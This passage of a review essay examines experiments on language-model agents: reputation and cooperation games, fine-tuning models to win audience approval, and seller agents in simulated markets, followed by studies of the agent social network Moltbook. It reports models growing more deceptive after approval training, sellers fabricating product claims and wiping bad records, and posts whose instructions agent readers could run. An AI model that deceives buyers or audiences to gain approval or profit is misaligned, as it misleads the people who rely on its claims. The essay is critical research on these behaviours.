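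ALIGN's use of copies of one model may also have helped. Agents that reason the same way are likely to draw the same conclusion from a record, so each can predict fairly well how the others will respond. CoopEval's agents faced models that might interpret the same record differently. If this is the main reason, ALIGN's results apply more to a company running many copies of one model than to an open marketplace.

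Two fairly simple experiments would help to settle this: running RepuNet with random partners, and adding written judgements to CoopEval.

### Language models as judges

If written judgements are that influential, it matters what language models approve of. Wei and colleagues examined which behaviour they approve of in group games, where the most successful norms follow the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". Without further guidance, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to image scoring. With richer information about the group, language models approved more of withholding contributions as punishment, but they still didn't follow the whole rule.

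The main problem with such judges is that image scoring gives a bad mark to a good member who stops contributing because exactly one of the others is bad. The successful norms require only five particular judgements, and one of them is that this member keeps its good reputation. Image scoring gets the other four right. They concern groups where all the other members are good: whatever a member's own reputation, contributing must earn a good mark and refusing a bad one. Image scoring also approves of members who keep contributing alongside a known defector, but this leniency is a lesser problem.

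In that respect these judges are too harsh on the members who enforce the norm. As in the donation game, members could protect their reputations only by continuing to help the defector. Language models used as platform moderators could likewise be too harsh on sellers who refuse to deal with a known cheat.

### Reasoning models and paid sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models are willing to sanction others when doing so, unlike writing a critical message, reduces their own payoff. The agents played a repeated public goods game and could choose between an institution without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some conventional models sustained high cooperation, but reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had much more trouble cooperating.

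The later experiments suggest that selfish behavior depends on more than whether a model uses reasoning. In CoopEval, models without reasoning also defected almost all the time when there was no mechanism. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated in about half of its choices in most games. In the gossip study, the reasoning models and two of the four chat models never helped without gossip. With gossip, reasoning models helped about as much as chat models did.

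Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models aren't inherently less cooperative but respond more to incentives. This fits their own results well but fits CoopEval's less well, where the models did poorly even though reputation could have made cooperation rewarding. However, defecting is also the best response to partners who are expected to defect regardless of one's record, so a model that follows incentives can end up in either a cooperative or a defecting equilibrium.

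These prompts also told the models to pursue their own payoff, so defecting in a one-off dilemma was a way of following instructions. A company may give its agent quite different instructions, and the experiments can't show how the agent would behave with them.

The models are also no longer current. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and the newest models in the three experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra or later versions of Gemini. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the same games without a mechanism, so there is little reason to assume that these cooperation rates hold for newer models.

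## Experiments in which language models chase approval or ratings

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write messages that an audience prefers, then checked whether the messages had become less honest. This training changed the models' weights, which had stayed fixed in the cooperation games.

The study used two small models that anyone can download and retrain, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches based on biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay true to the source.

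In the sales task, training worked like this:

1. The model writes two pitches for the same product, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated customers comment on both pitches and choose one. GPT-4o mini plays all twenty, using a different character description for each.
3. The training procedure discards the losing pitch and adjusts the weights to make the winning pitch, and the reasoning behind it, more likely.

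This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for dishonesty and other problems.

The table shows El and Zou's main results, with the base rates behind them in the last column.

| Task | Gain in approval | Increase in dishonesty | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
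|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

The increases in dishonesty amount to about 3 more deceptive pitches, 13 more speeches with disinformation and 31 more posts with disinformation per thousand messages. The percentages in the two middle columns aren't comparable. A 6.3% gain in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of choices against its untrained version, instead of 50%. The increases in dishonesty are relative to a small starting number, which makes them look much larger.

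Two of the three pairs also combine figures from different training runs, and only the social media pair comes from a single run. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. In the election task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increase in disinformation comes from Qwen.

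The sales result is weak for another reason. GPT-4o checked the messages three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the other check. The social media result is much more solid, since disinformation nearly tripled in all three checks.

"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The definition covers invented facts, but it would also cover a true number that the model knew from elsewhere.

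### Did the pursuit of approval cause the dishonesty?

El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts. Across the five measures and two models, problems increased in nine of ten cases. The pattern is fairly consistent, but it doesn't establish that dishonest messages became more common because the audience preferred them.

Qwen's deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with rejection fine-tuning, although its sales hardly changed. On social media, Llama gained engagement while its disinformation fell, from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages might also make it less faithful to its sources, no matter which messages are chosen. The experiment didn't include a control model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have tested this.

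The experiment is also limited because its simulated audience sees only the messages. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A simulated customer who chooses that case never receives it, so they can't return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. The training therefore rewarded a good first impression, which is only part of a reputation.

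The characters weren't a cross-section of shoppers or voters either; one published example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles, the trained models still gained approval, and populism and deceptive marketing still rose. But the average increase in election disinformation disappeared and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, so what a model learns evidently depends on the audience used to train it.

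Thirty-eight people made 925 choices between sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for sales pitches. But the participants couldn't check the pitches' claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and penalise fabrications.

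When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, an existing safeguard blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Trained, chosen and instructed gaming

El and Zou's models had fixed instructions to be faithful, and the models' behaviour changed because training changed their weights. A model that training has made less honest, because dishonest messages won approval, can stay that way after the ratings stop.

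Gaming is chosen when a model cheats, without any change to its weights, because its prompt describes a situation that rewards cheating. Changing the incentives may be enough to stop it. Gaming is instructed when the prompt tells the model to cheat. Experiments with instructed cheats can measure how much damage they do and how well others resist them, but can't show that a model would cheat on its own initiative.

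Three market experiments from 2026 cover the chosen and instructed kinds. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues studied sellers that buyers could rate, in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Yang, Fan and colleagues looked for a reputation penalty that works when the platform can't verify sellers' claims, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. In Karten and colleagues' used-car market, one operator runs several seller identities.

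| Experiment | What the prompt or set-up asked for | Kind of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Win over the audience, but stay true to the source | Trained |
| Lei and colleagues | Maximise profit; sellers may advertise any quality | Chosen |
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary sellers | Maximise long-run sales; omitting a rival's attractive claim loses buyers | Chosen, with encouragement |
| Yang and colleagues, strategic seller | Make as many claims as possible, even unfounded ones, without drawing too many complaints | Instructed |
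| Karten and colleagues | Advertise poor cars as better ones under several identities | Instructed |

### Sellers that may lie about quality

Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers in a ten-round market. Sellers decided what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. The platform set the prices.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
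|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers learned the true quality after the purchase and gave the seller a thumbs up or down. From a certain round onward, sellers could also wipe their record and start again, which is the risk described in the theory of whitewashing.

On average, 46 of the 357 units sold in each run (about 13%) were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality. In another set of runs with the same kind of rating system, 26% of listings were deceptive, and the sellers wiped their records about 11 times per run. Nobody had told the sellers to do either, but the prompt stated the profit from selling low-quality goods as high-quality, so they didn't have to discover this tactic themselves.

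The sellers cheated surprisingly little. A seller's budget each round covered nine low-quality units, which would earn $54 if it passed them all off as high-quality, or four high-quality units, which would earn only $16. Buyers also bought everything on offer in every run, so no seller lost business because of a bad rating. The sellers may have believed the prompt's claim that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and they may also have had some tendency to be honest anyway. Either way, the experiment didn't test how well a real loss of customers would deter them.

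Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers every round and kept the questions out of the sellers' memory. Each question offered an exploitative option and an honest one. All the sellers said they would sell low-quality goods if this were the final round. They chose to wipe a damaged record in 63% of answers, but chose in only 16% to cheat during the delay before ratings became visible.

These numbers are much weaker evidence of intent than they look, because the sellers were answering hypothetical questions that suggested the exploitative answer rather than making their own plans. In the question about the final round, sellers were told that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted. In the question about wiping the record, every seller was told that it had many bad reviews because of its past fraud, whether or not it had ever cheated.

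### Making sellers stake money on their claims

As a defence against cheating, sellers in this market could offer a warrant, which staked $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A cheating seller who is challenged loses $2 instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when p exceeds one quarter.

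| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers and sellers both did better with warrants, and honest sellers got their stakes back. But the penalty can't fully explain the improvement, because warrants were optional and buyers also bought goods without them. A seller could still have cheated without a warrant and kept the full $6. Perhaps sellers expected buyers to avoid goods without a warrant. The prompt's rules about false advertising may also have made honesty more prominent, even for sellers that risked nothing.

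To test the system under pressure, Lei and colleagues posted alarming messages about higher platform fees, a price war or an overdue loan in a chat channel for sellers. With ratings alone, deceptive sales averaged 7 to 10 per run with these messages, compared with 46 without them. Sellers could talk to each other only in the runs with alarming messages, so the conversation may have made them more honest. Testing this would require runs with the chat channel but no alarming messages.

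Warrants reduced deceptive sales to zero after the message about fees and to one after the message about debt. After the message about a price war, deceptive sales averaged 8 with warrants and 10 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Penalties when nobody can check the claims

A warrant works only if someone can settle disputes over it. In Lei and colleagues' market, a buyer could pay $1 to prove that a product was low-quality. Yang and colleagues studied the harder case, where the platform receives complaints but has no way to determine which are justified.

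Their sellers wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each seller saw its competitors' listings and some of the product's true attributes, and could add claims of its own. The researchers had the full product records, so they could measure fabrication as the share of added claims that the records didn't support. The sellers were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

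Sellers told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competition. But the competition consisted of further instructions in the same prompt. One version said that beating competitors was the seller's only objective, and another told the seller to ignore generic disclaimers. These sellers were following one of two conflicting instructions, so the result is better evidence that honesty instructions are weak than that the models deceive spontaneously.

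Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction. The most effective one warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a loss of reputation. When the models were under pressure to win, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%. Sellers hardly fabricated when their product had no close competitors.

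As buyers, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini also chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 95% of the time. That isn't unreasonable for a buyer who can't check either listing, because the extra features would be worth having if they were real, but it means an honest seller in such a market loses sales from the start.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation by

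c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

and does nothing if the complaint rate is below 7.5%. The reputation is a number between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the threshold lets an honest seller escape punishment for ordinary errors. If 17.5% of a seller's buyers complain, the penalty is 0.46c for a seller with a perfect reputation and 0.28c for one at 0.5.

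The penalty increases with reputation because the simulation assumes that buyers look less closely at the claims of trusted sellers and so complain less when misled. A real platform would have to estimate this effect. Yang and colleagues say that complaints alone don't reveal it and suggest using audits.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP but lost 11% without the threshold. They lost 9% under a strong fixed penalty and 4% under each of three established methods of scoring reputation.

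### Lower ratings alone didn't make sellers honest

The penalty on its own barely changed what sellers wrote. They kept fabricating even though they could see their rating and sales every round and their prompt said that sales depended on reputation. CARP still gave buyers some protection, because sellers with bad ratings sold less.

Fabrication fell sharply only when Yang and colleagues added a note to the prompt after a drop in reputation. The note said that the seller's last change to its listing was hurting it and told it to "Reverse that specific change this round." When the note didn't stay in the prompt, sellers went back to fabricating as soon as their reputation recovered. A version that stayed cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, to 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

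Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty rather than compliance. Sellers whose reputation never fell didn't get the note and kept lying. A neutral note of the same length, inserted at the same times, had no effect, so the sellers weren't simply reacting to an extra message.

But only the effective note contained an order. To separate self-interest from obedience, the researchers would have to give the same order to sellers that hadn't suffered a penalty. Another result suggests that the order mattered. When the prompt explained in every round how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 50%. Sellers whose written reasoning indicated that they understood the incentive often didn't act on it.

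The experiment lasted only six rounds, so it can't rule out that sellers would eventually have learned from their ratings without help. But it does show that displaying a score to a language model may not be enough to make the score work as a reward.

Only buyers filed complaints in the simulation. If rivals filed enough false complaints to push an honest seller from 5% to 17.5%, CARP would penalize that seller exactly as it penalizes a liar. Because the penalty grows with reputation, this attack would hurt the most trusted sellers most.

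### Cheats that follow instructions

Yang and colleagues also tested CARP against a seller told to exploit it. They told the seller that the platform forgives a small rate of complaints, but not what the limit was, and instructed it to make as many attractive claims as possible while staying just below that limit.

The models were bad at this. They fabricated 47–77% of their added claims, went over the limit and lost their reputation. They misled between 24% and 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated the best strategy exactly would have misled 2.3%, because staying under the limit leaves little room for lying. Two of the established scoring methods contained the instructed cheat about as well as CARP did.

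The limit protects buyers less when complaints are less informative. The harm from a perfectly calculating cheat rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if 20% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

In the used-car market, Karten and colleagues built the fraud into the set-up. Falling ratings exposed the operator's identities fairly well. Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while the fraudulent ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But ordinary buyers, played by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, didn't systematically use that difference.

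The first defence was a better prompt for buyers. It listed typical prices for each level of quality, included a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and instructed the buyer to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and its own past purchases. When half of the sellers were fraudulent, the new prompt reduced the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30% with Gemini buyers. Trading volume stayed about the same, and buyers came close to breaking even instead of losing heavily.

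Karten and colleagues then trained a buyer, using the small model Qwen 3.5 9B. Detecting fraudulent sellers made up 40% of its reward, and the rest was split equally between its gains from purchases and the health of the market. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and its rate of buying from fraudulent sellers was 11%. The improvement is small compared with the variation during training, when the detection rate ranged from 87% to 95%. But the researchers raised the number of fraudulent sellers from three to about seven out of twelve as training progressed, so even a steady rate suggests some progress.

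The trained buyer's rate of honest purchases stayed low, between 17% and 33%. This may be partly because the rules allow at most one purchase per round. The reward may also contribute, because if turning down a fraudulent car counts as detecting it, a buyer can earn that part of the reward by turning down every car, though it then gains nothing from buying good ones. An overcautious buyer harms an honest seller as much as a false accusation does.

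Only one of the twelve buyers in each training market was learning, and none of the fraudulent sellers were. A buyer trained against fixed sellers could do much worse against sellers that, like El and Zou's models, keep training on whatever persuades it.

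## Observation of an agent-only social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went online on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts in topic communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. Thousands of people set up agents there for their own reasons, whereas in the experiments with language models, researchers chose the agents' goals and how ratings could affect them.

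Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write the code. Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Moltbook then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and 2 million posts, though far fewer agents were active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. That is twice as many posts as Moltbook claimed in March, so agents probably kept posting under Meta, but it is unclear how busy the site is now.

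### How agents join, post and vote

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. The owner gives the agent a link, the agent registers itself, and the owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. From then on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook that tells it to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post, and works through it. OpenClaw calls this cycle a heartbeat. At first it ran every four hours or more, and from 5 February it ran every 30 minutes.

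Agents on Moltbook earn karma from votes, and its feeds rank posts by score, so votes should affect how many readers a post gets. But Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Form Without Function* that agents get no reward for taking part. Readers are useful to an agent that promotes a cryptocurrency, but an agent that posts only because posting is on its checklist doesn't obviously lose anything when nobody reads its posts.

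Votes could still influence agents by any of the three routes described earlier (foresight, updating and selection). Updating would require agents to see how their old posts had scored, and it isn't clear that they did. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no memory between sessions. The checklist also had no step for reading replies to an agent's own posts until about 1 March.

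Selection would work through owners switching off unpopular agents. When Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data on 9 March, 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had been silent for more than two days. But they don't break this figure down by karma, so we can't tell whether unpopular agents were more likely to go silent. Owners may just have lost interest.

### Telling agents from people

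A person who sees a post do well can tell an agent to write another like it. The agent's posts would then change in response to votes, even though it was the person who learned from them. So it matters how much of Moltbook's content people prompted.

People had plenty of opportunity to control or impersonate agents on Moltbook. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that the news site 404 Media found a security flaw that let anyone post as any agent. Posts about machine consciousness and a new religion had made Moltbook famous, and many readers took them as the agents' own ideas.

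Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.3.

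Li classified the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times over two weeks. Li counted agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%), those with values above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and the rest as ambiguous (29.9%). None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced came from a clearly autonomous agent.

Regular timing is reasonable evidence that a program chose when to post. Irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person, because an agent doesn't post at every heartbeat. Suppose it wakes exactly every 30 minutes and posts one time in ten, at random. The coefficient of variation is then √(1 − 0.1), or 0.95, although nobody has touched it. The change in the heartbeat on 5 February would have made such an agent's record more irregular still. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents, most of which acted far too fast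 for a person to be typing. (They counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li counted only posts.)

Li's main check on the method uses an unplanned shutdown of Moltbook. After the security breach, the site went offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

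This is less convincing than it looks. An owner who reconnects an agent quickly is paying attention, but may still leave the posting to the agent. The outage could also have made agents look irregular. An agent with ten intervals of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 gets a coefficient of 1.5, so unless Li excluded the outage, any agent that posted before and after it could count as human-influenced for that reason alone. The 36.9% figure also doesn't match the final data, in which 54.8% of agents were irregular. It is close to the 36.8% reported in an earlier version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, which covered less than half as many posts.

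The earlier version also reported that irregular agents were more likely to have promotional content and throwaway owner accounts. In the larger dataset, neither content nor ownership was significantly related to timing. The share of posts that people prompted therefore remains very uncertain, and the studies of votes described below treat all the accounts as AI agents.

The number of separate owners is just as hard to determine. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that all but eight of 106,916 linked X accounts controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But this pattern doesn't rule out a Sybil attack, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had neither a picture nor a description. Li also found four accounts that produced 32% of all comments and coordinated them to within a second.

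### Votes that carry little information

Hardly anyone voted, and almost nobody voted down. The table shows what Zerhoudi and colleagues collected over 40 days.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Total upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

On Moltbook, 99.1% of posts had no downvotes. Downvotes made up 0.6% of the votes on posts, compared with an estimated 10–20% on Reddit. An agent could therefore expect no punishment whatever it wrote, and both good and bad comments normally got no response.

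Zerhoudi and colleagues measured features of posts such as length and links, and found that they had little to do with the votes agents did cast. The correlation between upvotes and length was 0.06. Upvotes were more closely related to the number of comments (0.32), perhaps because early votes move a post up the feed, where more agents see it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that upvotes grow less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, which isn't how people vote. Length and links are crude measures of quality, so the low correlations don't prove that agents voted at random.

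A better test is whether votes punished harmful conduct. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. These ten received a higher ratio of upvotes to downvotes than the site as a whole. They had collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes for each downvote, compared with about 196 across the site.

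Karma is even harder to interpret. The account with the most karma in this dataset had 235,000 and only four posts. The most popular post on the site got 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have received at most about 31,000 upvotes. In another dataset from the same period, karma values ran up to 14.6 million, more than three times all the upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted. Ordinary voting on posts did not produce these totals, but scripts or tampering during the security breach may have.

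Agents with high karma got more attention, and posts by those with more than 1,000 karma got a response 95.8% of the time. Posts by agents with negative karma also got responses more often than average, at 49.6%, with 63 comments per post. A bad reputation was therefore no handicap for an agent that wanted replies. Similarly, downvoted commenters on human news sites still got the attention they may have wanted.

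The lack of votes may be partly due to the heartbeat, the checklist agents followed. Moltbook's reference file encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but voting didn't become a step in the heartbeat until about 1 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignore general advice and carry out explicit steps. The voting data support this only weakly. After the change, for which there are only four days of data, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

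The same revision included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%. This drop is far larger than any measured effect of votes on Moltbook, though activity was also falling for other reasons.

### Did votes change what agents wrote?

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that agents ignore the community's feedback, but Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MoltNet* that they respond strongly to social rewards.

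Both turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts on similar subjects get similar embeddings, so researchers can measure how much the content of an agent's posts has changed.

Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's history into consecutive blocks of ten posts. Within a block, they picked out the best-scored three and the worst-scored three. They then looked at the next ten posts. If the agent learned from its votes, these should be closer to the best three than the earlier block was, and further from the worst three. The measure adds up the two movements:

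net progress = change in distance from the worst posts − change in distance from the best posts

Suppose a block of posts is on average 0.30 away from both its best three and its worst three. If the next block is 0.25 from the best and 0.35 from the worst, net progress is 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.10.

An agent's posts also change for reasons unrelated to votes. Li, Li and Zhou therefore repeated the calculation after randomly shuffling the scores within each block. Shuffling preserved the changes in the writing and broke only the link between a post and its score. The real results centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones. The same was true when they compared word sequences instead of meaning.

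Shuffling makes this a well-controlled comparison, but the votes often don't distinguish one post from another. If an agent's ten posts scored 4, 1 and eight zeros, one of the "best" three and all of the "worst" three had no upvotes. More than half of all posts on Moltbook had none, so many blocks must have looked like this. With so many ties, the test could easily miss a small effect.

The test also covers only agents with at least two full blocks, or 20 posts, whereas the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. Some of the busiest accounts repeatedly posted nearly identical text. Their best and worst posts have the same content, so net progress is close to zero whether or not the agent responds to votes. Because the embeddings mainly reflect subject and wording, the test could also miss an agent that had learned to post more often, at better times or with more accurate facts.

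Feng and colleagues looked instead at what happened after each agent's most upvoted post. Their data cover 148,335 agents and about a million posts from Moltbook's first month.

An analysis of 45,275 agents measured the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, and treated a share above one half as a sign that the reward had encouraged the agent. The average share was about 60% among agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% among those with a karma of 5. By this measure, many agents posted less after their most upvoted post than before it.

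One half is also too high a benchmark. If each of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be the most popular, the expected share of posts that follow it is (n − 1)/2n, or 33% for an agent with three posts and 45% for one with ten. Chance alone would therefore produce a share of about 35% for agents that posted three or four times.

The 60% among high-karma agents is higher than any figure this calculation gives, so chance doesn't explain it, but timing might. In early February, when the heartbeat became more frequent and posts multiplied, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. An agent that joined in January and kept posting probably had its most popular post early, when there was less competition, and wrote most of its posts afterwards. Comparing its posting rate with that of similar agents that had no popular post, as Lambert and colleagues did on Reddit, would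 have controlled for timing.

### Moving away from the persona

Feng and colleagues put most weight on a result about personas. Many agents have a short public description of who they are and what interests them. For 9,214 agents with such a description and at least three posts, Feng and colleagues measured how similar the posts were to the description before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and the average fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents giving up their stated identity in response to reward.

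But similarity was falling whether or not a post had been popular. In a separate analysis of agents active for at least a week, Feng and colleagues found that the cumulative average similarity fell from 0.509 on day one to 0.476 by day seven. If activity was spread evenly over the week, similarity on the later days averaged about 0.47, or 0.04 below the first day. After a popular post, it fell by 0.09. The trend over time may therefore explain part of that fall, but it isn't clear that it explains all of it. The two analyses also aren't fully comparable because the first one includes comments.

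Token-minting posts could explain much of the rest. Agents created units of a cryptocurrency called mbc-20 by posting a short line of code, and these posts made up 57.2% of all posts in the data. On 9 February alone there were 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. An agent that described itself as a philosopher and then started minting tokens would show a sharp drop in similarity. If a minting post had a similarity of 0.05 (an invented figure), an agent's average would fall from 0.345 to 0.256 if only 30% of its later posts were minting posts. Agents were selected for the comparison by the length of their persona, their number of posts and their votes, not by what their posts contained.

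A result from Li, Li and Zhou counts against this explanation. They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten posts, and found that the agents' writing didn't change in any common direction. If large numbers of agents had switched from ordinary text to minting, their writing should have changed in the same way. However, the two datasets may contain different numbers of minting agents. Repeating Feng and colleagues' comparison without the minting posts would show whether this explanation is right.

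The persona result also lacks a shuffled baseline. If similarity was falling throughout an agent's history, splitting that history at any post would show a decline, so the split at the most upvoted post has to be compared with a split at a randomly chosen one. Feng and colleagues report that the agents with the most popular posts were more likely to drift. This could be because reward caused the drift, or because these agents had been around longer.

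It is unclear whether the agents had a persona to lose. Feng and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.345 between agents' descriptions and the posts those agents wrote before their success. When they paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, the median was higher, at 0.49. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that many agents never wrote about the topics in their descriptions.

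| | Li, Li and Zhou | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts as a response** | The next ten posts are more like the best-scored ones | Later posts are less like the persona; more posts follow the most upvoted one |
| **Compared with** | The same posts with shuffled scores | The same agent before its most upvoted post |
| **Result** | No response | A response in 71% of agents, by the persona measure |
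| **What the measure could miss** | Small effects, posting frequency, accuracy, agents with few posts | Whether the change would have happened without the votes, and whether it went towards what voters liked |

The two results are compatible. An agent can drift away from its description without moving towards the posts that earned it votes, and only movement towards those posts would mean that votes had taught it what to write. Li, Li and Zhou tested for that movement and didn't find it. Their evidence is better because of the shuffled scores, so votes on Moltbook most likely had little or no effect on what agents wrote about. Whether votes made agents write more is still open.

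This gives little evidence of how agents would respond to votes they could see and had a reason to care about. A randomised test like the one Muchnik and colleagues ran with human readers would be fairly simple. Researchers could give some new posts an extra upvote, record whether the score appears in the agent's prompt, and compare what the agents write next.

### Warnings and complaints

Agents on Moltbook rarely voted against each other, but they did object in their replies. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to study how agents replied to posts that contained instructions. Such instructions can be dangerous when the readers are programs that can carry them out.

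A post counted as containing instructions if it had at least one word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "must" and "how to". By this measure, 18.4% of posts contained instructions. Replies counted as norm enforcement if they contained expressions such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Such warnings were more common under posts with instructions than under other posts, while insults were rare under both.

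The word lists are imprecise. "Use" appears in many harmless posts, and a reply that contains "risky" may be agreeing with a post about risk. A post about computer security would probably contain instructions and attract replies about safety even if no agent disapproved of anything. The difference in vocabulary is consistent with norm enforcement, but someone would have to read a sample of the replies to confirm that agents were enforcing norms.

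Feng and colleagues give clearer examples, because the minting posts gave agents something specific to object to. They searched 160 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency for posts discussing the flood of minting posts. Of the 886 they found, 305 (34%) were complaints. One agent wrote that every other post was "mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 submolts that discussed the flood but had not been hit by it.

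The data contain roughly 597,000 minting posts, almost 2,000 for each of these complaints. Minting posts appeared in 47 of the 160 submolts and drew complaints in only 21 of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforced norms. Their software, trained on human debates, classified only 0.01% of the relations between messages as disagreement. The software may have missed polite warnings, but the low figure fits with objections being rare.

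A rebuke acts as a sanction only if the agent receives it and changes its behaviour as a result. None of the Moltbook studies described here, including those by Manik and Wang and by Feng and colleagues, followed criticised agents to see whether they changed. There is reason to doubt that they did. Many complaints about minting were separate posts that the minting agents may never have seen, and a script that posts the same line of code all day doesn't read replies. 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and agents had no explicit step for checking replies during most of the period.

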